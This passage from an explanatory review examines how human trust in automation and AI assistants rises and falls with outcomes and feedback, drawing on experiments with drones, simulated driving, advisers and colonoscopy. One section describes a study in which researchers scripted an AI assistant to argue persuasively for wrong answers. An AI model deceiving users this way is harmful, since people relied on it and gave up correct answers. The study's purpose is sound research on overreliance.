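| After one failure and then four successes | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| After ten trials, with two failures at the start | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| After ten trials, with two failures at the end | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Trust lost to one failure after 90 trials, 72 of them successes | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The order of outcomes doesn't affect a count, while smoothing gives the most recent outcomes more weight. The two also differ in how much each new outcome changes trust, as the last row shows. For someone who counts, each new trial is a smaller share of the total, so trust becomes harder to change, whereas for someone who smooths, the hundredth failure carries as much weight as the first.

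Which rule is rational depends on whether the controller's capability can change. If it never changes, counting is right, because old batches are as informative as new ones. If it can change, for example because a sensor clogs, old batches may not reflect the controller's current capability. Suppose an operator started with *S* at 10 and has watched 100 batches go right 95% of the time when the success rate falls to 60%. Trust would take about 110 more batches to fall halfway to the new rate by counting, but only about seven by smoothing with *s* at one eleventh. However, smoothing also lowers trust in a steady 95% controller by about nine points after every chance failure.

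When Lee and See say that trust has inertia, they could mean a fixed lag of a few trials, as in the juice plant, or a resistance to change that grows with experience until the operator hardly responds at all. The second kind is much more dangerous when a system that has long worked well starts to fail.

### The Beta model of Guo and Yang

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, wanted a model with three properties that earlier experiments had found:

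- Trust at any moment depends strongly on trust the moment before.
- Failures usually change it more than successes do.
- It settles down as a person goes on using the same system.

This version of the counting rule gives successes and failures unequal weights. Each person has a positive tally, α, and a negative tally, β, and their predicted trust is *α ÷ (α + β)*. A success adds *wˢ* to α, and a failure adds *wᶠ* to β. Each person also has their own starting tallies.

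The first property holds because the tallies carry over from trial to trial. The second, that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it, holds for most people when *wᶠ* is larger than *wˢ*. But someone who trusts the system very little has little trust to lose, so they can gain more from a success than they lose from a failure, even though failures are weighted more heavily. The third holds because each outcome is added to an ever larger total and so changes trust less.

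The unequal weights have a consequence that Guo and Yang derive but don't dwell on. If a system is right in a proportion *r* of trials, trust in the long run settles at

*r × wˢ ÷ (r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ)*

With equal weights, this equals *r*. With Guo and Yang's illustrative weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, trust settles at 0.78 for a 90% reliable system and 0.48 for a 70% reliable one. If we can read these ratings as probabilities, a person who always gives failures extra weight will never reach calibrated trust, because more experience only makes them more certain of an estimate that is too low.

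Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones. Each participant steered the drones with a joystick and checked their camera images for threats, but could see only one task's display at a time. A detector that was 70, 80 or 90% reliable reported whether there was danger. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, over about an hour.

To predict one person's trust, the model learned the typical range of weights and starting tallies from the other 38 people. It then used that person's first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that, and the record of the drones' successes and failures. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for a third model, Optimo. Guo and Yang had to simplify the other two models so that all three used the same information, which may have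 put those two at a disadvantage. They attribute their model's lower error mainly to the fact that it accounts for trust settling over time, whereas in the other two a late failure counts as much as an early one.

The model still depended on the ratings. Its error was 0.059 when it received one every second trial and 0.085 when it received one every 25 trials. Guo and Yang do not report the error from assuming that trust stays at its last reported value. For people whose trust has settled, the model might not do much better than that assumption.

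The model did not fit some participants. Guo and Yang sorted people into "Bayesian decision makers", who followed the model, "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Four people gave ratings near the bottom of the scale almost every time. The sorting is partly circular because one of its two measures was the model's own error, so an oscillator is to some extent just someone the model predicted badly. But Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed a great deal with the automation's capability and other people's changed very little.

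Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes a system of constant ability, whose success or failure is clear-cut and known immediately. A growing tally of outcomes suits a system that doesn't change, but it would be a poor guide to how people respond to one that deteriorates, or to an AI assistant that improves with an update.

*TIP* (2023) extends the same approach to teams, where people also learn from each other. When a teammate reports how much they trust a robot, the other person compares that report with their own previous trust and adjusts their own tallies. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully.

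### Ratings that stay put

Each of these rules implies that trust moves a little after every outcome. In the largest set of ratings discussed here, it mostly doesn't.

The data come from the experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, in which 240 American participants did ten trials on each of three tasks with the help of a simulated AI assistant. The AI followed a script that made it right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied between participants. On each trial, people chose to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, so unlike a pump operator on manual control, they could see how the AI had done even when they had not used it. After that, they stated, from 0 to 100, how likely the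 AI was to be right next time.

The researchers compared each change in belief with the change given by the Beta-Bernoulli rule, which depends on each person's *S*. People can't report *S* directly, so before each task the researchers asked what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. The gap between the two answers should equal *1 ÷ (S + 1)*, so a person who starts at 80% and would move to 82% after a right answer or 73% after a wrong one has an *S* of about 10. Not everyone's answers made sense under this formula, and the researchers had to assume a value of *S* for some participants.

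On average, beliefs moved about half as far as the rule required. *The Belief Update Gate* reanalysed the 7,200 trials and found that this average combines two different kinds of response. The stated belief did not change after 67.3% of trials, and it changed by less than five points after 76.4%. The slope relating actual to required changes was 0.494 overall, where 1 would be a perfect match, but 0.949 among the reports that moved.

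The second figure exaggerates how strongly people respond, because it covers only the occasions when they changed their reports. It therefore can't show that people either ignore the evidence or learn from it almost perfectly. Suppose someone's belief falls by two points after each of three failures, but they move the slider only after the third, by six points. The recorded change is three times too large after the third failure and zero after the first two, which the second figure leaves out. A fairer figure is the slope of 0.719 for runs of ten trials in which a person's report changed at least twice, counting every trial in those runs. These people were also cautious, but less so than the overall average suggests.

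People's trust may also change when their reports don't. They may think a small change isn't worth reporting, or they may be tired from also rating their self-confidence and answering two questions about trust after every trial. Many people round their answers. If trust is at 80 and *S* is 10, then under the counting rule trust rises by 1.8 points after a success and falls by 7.3 after a failure. Someone who answers in steps of five would learn from both outcomes, but would leave the slider at 80 after the success and move it to 75 after the failure. When trust is high, rounding can therefore make people look more sensitive to failures than they are.

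Rounding could in principle produce most of the reports of unchanged trust. *The Belief Update Gate* fitted a version of the counting rule with rounded answers, which predicted no change after 67.2% of trials, close to the 66.7% observed in the runs used for this comparison. The plain counting rule predicted only 4.9%. However, the rounding model performed best for only 30 of the 656 runs, so it matches the overall share of these reports but explains few individuals.

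Some participants never moved the slider in all 30 trials. Rounding is a poor explanation, because the AI's results had differed from their stated beliefs about as much as from other participants' beliefs. By the end of a task, their beliefs were also off by 29.5 points on average, compared with 21.1 for everyone else, and reasonable rounding would not produce an error that large. They may have stopped paying attention to the AI's results or to the question.

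The reanalysis also compared the updating rules. A model of no change fit best in 35.5% of the runs, followed by smoothing with separate learning rates for good and bad news, at 26.1%. Smoothing with a single rate fit best in 4.3% of the runs, and the plain counting rule in 0.9%.

These shares are only a rough guide, because ten trials are too few to tell the rules apart reliably. When the researchers simulated people who followed the two-rate rule, their method identified that rule only 40% of the time. The scoring also favoured models with fewer adjustable parts, which helped the model of no change, but the counting rule had the same advantage and came last.

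The drone data favoured a form of counting, and the AI data favoured a form of smoothing. These results don't conflict much, because after only ten trials the trust of a person who counts has hardly begun to settle, so the main difference between the two rules has little chance to appear. In both cases, the better model allowed successes and failures to carry different weights.

The AI data also show signs of beliefs settling. People changed their reported beliefs after about 37% of the first three trials in a task and after 29 to 33% of later ones. They were also much more likely to do so when the result was further from what they had expected. They carried part of their belief over from one task to the next.

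### Two swerves on a motorway

A failure in these experiments was one wrong answer or one bad trial, but in a car it may last twenty seconds, and the driver then has to decide how to treat a system that seems to be working again. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tracked trust through such a failure in a driving simulator, using 40 drivers with little or no experience of automated driving. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway, and the drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety.

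Each person made three drives of about 15 minutes. The first was in sunshine, and the automation worked well. The second was in heavy rain, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half their payment depended on how well they drove. On the third, the car twice swerved hard into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. This happened early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the rest. Over the intercom, the researchers asked drivers eight times per drive to rate their trust in the system at that moment from 1 to 7. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the drivers were looking.

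Drivers trusted the car less on the rainy drive than on the sunny one (an average of 3.8 against 5.7). They also took over more often (3.3 times against 1.3) and spent less of the time looking at the video (27% against 42%). The small drifts may partly explain these differences, since they were evidence about the automation as well as a source of risk.

Recovery is easiest to see in the group with early failures, because much of the drive remained afterwards. Their trust dropped immediately after the first swerve. It was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it fully recovered over the next two ratings. Drivers also watched the road more after the failure, but this increase faded as quickly as it had begun.

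Ebinger and colleagues had expected monitoring to fade slowly, as trust recovered slowly. If monitoring really did fade faster than trust recovered, drivers went back to their videos before their trust in the car had recovered. The researchers don't claim this, because they had usable eye-tracking data from only 19 people in this group, averaged over whole minutes, and could easily have missed a slow decline in monitoring.

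They treat the period of reduced trust as a drawback, because drivers lose the benefits of automation until they trust it again. Whether a quick recovery is desirable depends on why the car swerved. Nobody had told the drivers about the system's limitations or the cause of the failure. A car that has twice left its lane for no apparent reason may well do so again, and a few minutes of smooth driving are weak evidence that it won't. Under the counting rule, a driver who had expected a serious failure only once in a hundred drives would need 99 drives without a failure to make up for one failure.

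### Whether early or late failures do more harm

Ebinger and colleagues also hoped to settle a disagreement about whether early or late failures damage trust more. One earlier experiment, on automation outside cars, used a questionnaire after the session and found that late failures do more damage. Another added up changes in trust during the session and found the reverse.

The different answers may come from the different methods. Under the smoothing rule, with trust starting at 0.80 and two failures in ten trials, trust ends at 0.84 but averages only 0.76 over the ten trials if the failures come first. If they come last, it ends at 0.75 but averages 0.85. Late failures would therefore look worse on a questionnaire at the end, and early failures would look worse in a total over the session, even though the person reacted to every failure in the same way. Ebinger and colleagues make a similar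 criticism of adding up ratings, because the total includes the slow recovery from an early failure but the session ends before the recovery from a late one.

They therefore compared trust just before a failure with trust just after it. They expected early failures to reduce trust more, because drivers would not yet understand the system well enough to make sense of them. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.63).

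Smoothing predicts the same percentage loss from early and late failures, since each failure removes the same share of the driver's current trust. Counting predicts a smaller loss from late failures, because the driver has more good experience by then to weigh against them. The result is too imprecise to show which prediction is right. By our calculation from the published averages and spreads, it is compatible with a percentage loss up to 12 points larger after early failures than after late ones, or up to 19 points smaller.

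The early failures also came after every driver had already spent about half an hour with the automation, including the rainy drive with its small drifts. The researchers told drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, so that they would judge the three separately. But any driver who didn't believe this, or who carried over an opinion from the earlier drives anyway, would have met the "early" failure about two thirds of the way through their experience with the car. A better test would put the failure in some drivers' first minutes with the automation and follow everyone for the same length of time afterwards.

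## What happens when operators cannot tell whether the system was right

A driver whose car swerves into the next lane knows at once that the automation has failed. Someone who asks an AI assistant whether to change jobs may wait years to find out whether the advice was good, and may not be sure even then. An outcome can change trust appropriately only if the operator learns of it and can tell what it shows about the automation. Four things can get in the way:

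- The operator never gets a verdict. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the example of a college that rejects an applicant and so never sees how that student would have done. A pump operator who has switched to manual control has much the same problem.
- The verdict comes late, as with long-term investments.
- The operator knows the outcome but not its cause. A failed job application may mean that the AI wrote a poor letter or that another candidate was better.
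- The operator judges the system by a substitute for accuracy, such as how often it agrees with them.

### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on what happens when people cannot tell whether a system was right. It describes four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

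The researchers controlled how often the assistant was right by telling it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants adopted its answer.

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt very unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. It was also much harder for the assistant to persuade participants on the fifth question in this experiment, because it always argued for the wrong answer to the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average).

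| Fifth question | Assistant's record | Followed it, with feedback | Followed it, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (Experiments 1 and 2) | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct (Experiment 3) | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much more on the assistant that had been right, but without feedback, an assistant's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance (p = 0.35), so it doesn't show that people preferred the assistant that was always wrong.

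Everyone in that group who followed the assistant gave up a correct answer, so the 67% is not a success rate. More of them did so than in the group that had the same assistant without feedback. Following it was still a reasonable bet, because the assistant had been right four times out of four, while participants' most confident answers were wrong almost half the time.

Half the participants in Experiment 3 saw a one-line message naming the assistant's answer instead of having a conversation. Fewer of them changed their minds (17%, compared with 42% after a conversation), but feedback mattered in the same way. With feedback, 25% followed messages that had always been right and 6% followed messages that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

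People without feedback noticed some of the errors as they happened. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the assistant won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But people who had just resisted several false arguments were no more likely to resist the next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

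People's ratings of the assistant were sometimes more accurate than their decisions to follow it. In Experiment 2, they rated the assistant that was always right as making fewer errors than the other two, but followed all three equally. In Experiment 1, participants who received feedback rated the assistant that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them then sided with it. Many had little idea of the answer themselves, and Jones and colleagues estimate that 40% would have switched by chance.

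These participants had only five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing for being right. People with money or health at stake might check more if they have something to check against.

### Reliance that starts high

In Jones and colleagues' Experiment 2, reliance on the assistant was high from the first conversation and showed no clear trend after that. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the assistant more once it had proved reliable.

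Experiment 4 compared AI and human advisers. All 263 decision-makers received feedback, and their adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant with the same instructions to persuade. In the first conversation, before the advisers had a track record, people who initially disagreed with their adviser ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50%. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed from the start, the figures were 83% and 65%.

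By the last conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and "is lost rather than gained". The loss is clear, but their main comparison probably understates the gain. Advisers argued for the truth in about 80% of the disagreements in the first conversation but only half of those in the last, which made the last ones harder to win. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of true and false claims, a perfect record raised the AI's success rate from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04). Another version of the analysis gave a weaker result (p = 0.098).

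The human advisers were also easy to outperform. They were ordinary participants arguing about physics and probability, often for an answer they had not chosen themselves. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One argued that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Learning that such an adviser had been right might do little to improve their reputation, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer an AI to a human expert.

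### Judging a system by whether it agrees

Earlier researchers had found that people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that advisers' reputations form quickly and are easier to lose than to gain. Their participants estimated the dates of historical events and saw an adviser's estimate with a range around it. As Jones and colleagues point out, such advice contains clues to how good it is. A range of 900 years suggests that the adviser doesn't know the answer, and anyone who knows a little history will distrust an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450. Advice that only picks one of two answers offers fewer clues, and a fluent explanation can make a bad answer sound plausible.

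People can also use their own judgment as a rough check on an adviser's. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested this with 46 people who saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and chose the one with more dots. One of four recorded advisers then gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer. Each adviser was right either 80% or 60% of the time. Only half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong.

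The better advisers had more influence in both groups. If a person is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

*a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)*

The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. An adviser who is right 80% of the time would agree with them on 63% of trials, and one who is right 60% of the time would agree on 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only about an 8-point difference in agreement. That is hard to notice in a few trials, but each adviser in this experiment gave 100 opinions.

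People can check an adviser's answers against their own more precisely if they account for how confident they are. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer should give an adviser who disagrees a 20% chance of being right. Disagreement therefore counts heavily against an adviser when the person is sure, but very little when the person is guessing.

This method could not work in the experiments with the AI assistant because, by the same formula, agreement is 50% when *a* is 0.5, however good the adviser is. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that participants had been confidently right about two and confidently wrong about two, and they had every assistant agree with the participant twice. Participants therefore could not use agreement or confidence to tell which assistant was better. Outside the laboratory, people who know something about the subject would usually have more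 information to judge by.

Agreement is misleading when the person and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung created this situation in a second experiment, with another 46 people, by controlling how often each adviser agreed with right and wrong answers. The table, calculated from their design, shows the chance that the participant's first answer was right, given the adviser's advice. Before the advice, the chance was 70%.

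| Adviser's accuracy | How often the adviser agrees | Chance of being right if adviser agrees | Chance of being right if adviser disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 81% | 25% |
| 80% | 60% | 92% | 38% |
| 60% | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 63% |

People were slightly more likely to be right when the adviser in the third row disagreed with them, so it would be a mistake to take this adviser's agreement as reassurance. Yet participants without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and their ratings showed no effect of accuracy. Accurate advisers did have somewhat more influence on their decisions. With feedback, accuracy affected ratings more than agreement did, but people still preferred advisers who agreed with them.

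Lu and Yin found that people judge AI in a similar way. They had 301 people predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For the first 20 predictions, the researchers chose cases that most people felt sure about and had a model agree with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group. The model was right 70% of the time in every group, and nobody received feedback.

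All three groups then saw identical advice on ten more cases. The group that had experienced the most agreement with the model switched to its answer significantly more often than the group that had experienced the least, whether the model was right or wrong. Lu and Yin warn that people may over-rely on models that share their biases and neglect models that could correct those biases.

### An outcome with several possible causes

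The pump operator may wonder whether a sensor has clogged. With the success rates used earlier, an error is eight times as likely with a clogged sensor as with a clear one (40% versus 5%), so one known error is strong evidence of a clog.

Now suppose the operator sees only whether the milk spoils, and that a faulty heater ruins one in ten of the batches for which the pump ran correctly. If every controller error also ruins a batch, the chance of spoilage is 46% with a clogged sensor and 14.5% with a clean one. A spoiled batch is then only about three times as likely with a clog, so two spoiled batches give the operator roughly as much reason for doubt as one known error. The operator will lose too much trust in a sound controller if they forget about the heater, and will learn nothing about the pump if they blame the heater every time.

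People may also know that a system was wrong without knowing why. In Experiment 1, Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the assistant's false statements were honest errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to mislead them. Participants whose assistant was always wrong rated the two explanations almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The reason for the errors matters when people decide whether to rely on the assistant again, because an assistant that is bad at physics may still be good at recipes, but one set up to deceive could be wrong about anything.

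### Verdicts that come the next day

Late feedback makes trust even slower to change. In the earlier smoothing example, trust takes about seven batches to fall halfway to the controller's new, lower success rate. If laboratory results arrive 20 batches late, it takes about 27, and the operator makes decisions about the first 20 with no sign that anything has changed.

*A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) cites education research in which prompt feedback helped with immediate decisions and delayed feedback helped with long-term memory. The researchers were interested in military crews, who often can't find out during a mission whether the system was right but do review their performance afterwards.

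Fifty-three volunteers searched photographs for soldiers in five sessions of 30 images each, with two days between sessions. For each image, they had up to 30 seconds to decide whether a soldier was present, saw an AI's recommendation for five seconds, and then had ten seconds to make a final decision. In each session, they rated their trust in the AI and their self-confidence from 1 to 7 before the first image and after every ten images, which gave 20 trust ratings per person across the study.

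Participants received feedback the day after each session. Everyone saw a ranking with their own score and the best and worst scores. One group saw only this ranking. A second group also saw separate scores for their own first answers, the AI's answers and their final decisions. A third group saw the ranking and a review of six images, with the correct answer and the AI's explanation for each.

Fer and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict each trust rating. They left out the first session, when ratings varied much more than in later sessions. Participants in that session were new to the AI and had not yet received any feedback, so either familiarity or feedback could have made later ratings less variable.

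A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted the ratings best, explaining about 70% of their variation. That figure fell to 52% without each participant's initial trust rating and to 61% without the participant's identity. Removing the type of feedback lowered it by only two percentage points. Removing the running total of how the AI's errors compared with the participant's own improved the predictions very slightly.

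The content of the delayed feedback did little to improve the model's predictions, but that is weak evidence that people ignored it. Only one group saw the full scores, and the model recorded a zero for everyone else. The model also included information about each person's identity, which may have accounted for some of their reaction to the feedback. Nobody received immediate feedback, so the study can't show what effect the delay had.

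### What displays of performance achieve

Showing people the result of each case makes them rely on AI more if the AI is good, but improves their decisions less than one might hope. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 1,511 people in total, again about speed dating. Participants estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date, then saw the prediction of an AI that was about 79% accurate and revised their estimate. Some saw the actual outcome before moving on to the next couple, and some saw charts of which facts had influenced the AI.

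The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

*weight = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − AI's prediction)*

The weight people give the AI's prediction is the share of the distance they move toward it, so someone who moves from 40% to 60% when the AI predicts 80% gives it a weight of 0.5. Seeing the results raised this weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The explanations had smaller, inconsistent effects. But seeing the results made people's estimates significantly more accurate in only one experiment.

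Ahn and colleagues attribute this partly to more extreme responses. With feedback, people went beyond the AI's prediction in 21% of cases, compared with 8% without it, and moved in the opposite direction in 7%, compared with 3%. They often contradicted the AI after its advice had made an earlier estimate worse. The researchers call going beyond the AI's prediction overtrust, which seems too broad because estimates still improved, on average, when people went up to twice as far as the AI's prediction, and some participants may have worked out that its percentages were too cautious.

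People who are told a system's overall accuracy may also base their reliance on that figure instead of on how often the system agrees with them. Lu and Yin repeated their experiment with 466 people and told them, after the first 20 cases, that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those cases. People then relied more on the more accurate model, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect. There was a hint that people who had often disagreed with the 80% accurate model relied on it more than those who had usually agreed with it. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed began to doubt their own ability when they found out the model was right.

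But people can't tell from an overall success rate where a system fails. Fer and colleagues note that an AI with a 90% success rate may be wrong every time about one class of case. In *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, Seppelt (2009) worked on a display for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The display gives drivers continuous visual and auditory information about how close the system is to its operating limits. Seppelt concludes that this is a viable way to promote calibrated trust and reliance.

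Such a display can warn drivers before a failure, so they don't need to learn from the outcome. But engineers have to know the system's limits in advance, which is easier for a car's brakes and sensors than for an assistant that will answer almost any question.

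## What outcomes change besides trust

An operator who burns a batch while running the process by hand may switch the controller on for the next one because they now doubt their own ability, even though they trust the controller no more than before. Outcomes can also affect later decisions by eroding the operator's skill or changing what they expect of other machines. Operators tell their colleagues what happened, which can affect the colleagues' decisions too.

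### Self-confidence

Lee and Moray studied self-confidence in the same kind of simulated plant that they had used to study trust. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes a plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which operators could set to automatic or manual control. In work published in 1994, Lee and Moray compared operators' trust in the automatic controls with their confidence in running the plant by hand. Operators tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and to work by hand otherwise. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give the equation that Lee and Moray used to predict the percentage of automatic control:

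*use = φ × previous use + A × (trust − self-confidence) + B × individual bias + random variation*

The constants φ, A and B are weights. The bias term allows for the fact that some people prefer manual control whatever their ratings.

According to this equation, a two-point fall in self-confidence has the same effect on use as a two-point rise in trust, and an outcome that raises both ratings equally has no effect. This could happen after a good batch if the operator credits both the controller and their own supervision.

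In the equation, reliance also has its own inertia, separate from that of trust. If φ were 0.6, a lasting loss of self-confidence would eventually change use by 2.5 times as much as it did at first, because 60% of each change would carry over into the next period.

Recent data on AI roughly support the idea that people compare the two. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people repeatedly rated both the AI's chance of being right and their confidence in their own ability. When the analysis included both ratings, each predicted whether people let the AI answer. We can use the published coefficients to work out what would happen to someone who otherwise lets the AI answer half the time:

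- If their belief in the AI rose by ten points, they would let it answer about 55% of the time.
- If their self-confidence rose by ten points, they would let it answer about 46% of the time.
- If both rose by ten points, the figure would be about 51%.

The two effects nearly cancel out, as Lee and Moray's equation predicts. But the researchers did not control how confident people felt, so confident participants may have differed from the rest in other ways. Self-confidence had no significant effect on people's first choice in a task, before they had seen any results. This may be because self-confidence matters more once people have seen how well they do, or because the first choices provide much less data.

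*The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of research on automation that people can switch on and off. In these studies, a combination of trust and self-confidence affected whether people used the automation, but the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task did not. Accuracy could still matter indirectly, because people may adjust their trust after seeing the automation's results.

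### How self-confidence affects the reading of a result

Lee and Moray's equation treats trust and self-confidence as separate quantities and subtracts one from the other. Williams and colleagues cite two findings that don't fit this equation. In one experiment, people looking for signals relied on a system even though they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. In another, operators with high trust and high self-confidence tended to prefer more automation, although the equation implies that they would have no preference.

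Williams and colleagues therefore built a model in which trust and self-confidence affect each other. They collected data from 340 people who played a computer game several times, trying to finish quickly with few collisions. Players could turn automated assistance on or off. In the model, a player's trust and self-confidence are each either high or low at any moment. The model estimates these hidden states from the player's choices, self-ratings and results. The table shows how likely players in each state were to use the assistance.

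| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Low trust** | 51% | 10% |
| **High trust** | About 50% | 89% |

Trust strongly affected how much confident players used the assistance, but it had almost no effect on players who lacked confidence. If people simply compared their trust with their self-confidence, players with high trust and low self-confidence should have used the assistance most.

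The new model also predicted players' choices better. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the difference between trust and self-confidence. The comparison used a rather weak version of the older idea, though, because it left out the terms for previous use and individual bias. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the scores alone which feature of their model improved the predictions.

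Self-confidence may affect whom players credit or blame for a result. When performance improved, confident players usually kept the same level of trust and self-confidence. When performance got worse with medium or high assistance, players who had trusted the assistance were more than 90% likely to lose that trust. With low assistance, players who had high trust but low self-confidence tended to keep their trust, perhaps because the automation had done too little for them to blame it.

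The results for players with low trust and low self-confidence are harder to believe. With low assistance, their chance of moving to high trust was 99.8% after either an improvement or a deterioration. Williams and colleagues attribute this to these players crediting the automation for good results and blaming themselves for bad ones.

Another explanation is that the model can't distinguish high from low trust in players who lack confidence. The researchers decided which hidden states to call "high trust" after fitting the model, reasoning that people who trust automation rely on it more. Among players with low self-confidence, the two states had almost the same level of reliance, so the researchers had little basis for deciding which was which. It is still plausible that trust and self-confidence affect each other, but the exact probabilities for unconfident players deserve little weight.

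Feedback could help people tell whether they or the automation deserve the credit or blame for an outcome. An operator who sees only that a batch spoiled may lose trust in the controller, confidence in themselves, or both. Separate scores for the operator and the controller would make a wrong guess less likely. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines how feedback affects trust and self-confidence when the automation's reliability changes during use.

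### Loss of skill

An operator who leaves the pump on automatic for a year gets little practice at running it by hand. If their manual skill declines, both the choice they prefer and the best choice may change. With the success rates used earlier, an operator who gets 85 batches in 100 right by hand should take over when a clogged sensor cuts the controller's rate to 60. If the operator's rate has fallen to 50, they would spoil fewer batches by leaving the controller on until someone repairs the sensor. They may not know this, because they have no recent manual batches to judge by.

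Some of the field evidence on loss of skill comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. They examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6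 years of experience.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before the introduction and eight after.

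This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues point out that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The reason for the colonoscopy was also unknown for 37% of the patients in the main comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the two groups were alike.

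The results on AI days add to the doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If patients had stayed similar and only the doctors' unaided work had suffered, the detection rate with AI should have been around 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less effective both with and without AI, or the device raised detection much less than it had in the trial.

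The centres with the highest detection rates before they introduced AI had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, where unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Because the Norwegian registry doesn't record adenomas directly, the researchers measured how often doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 mm across.

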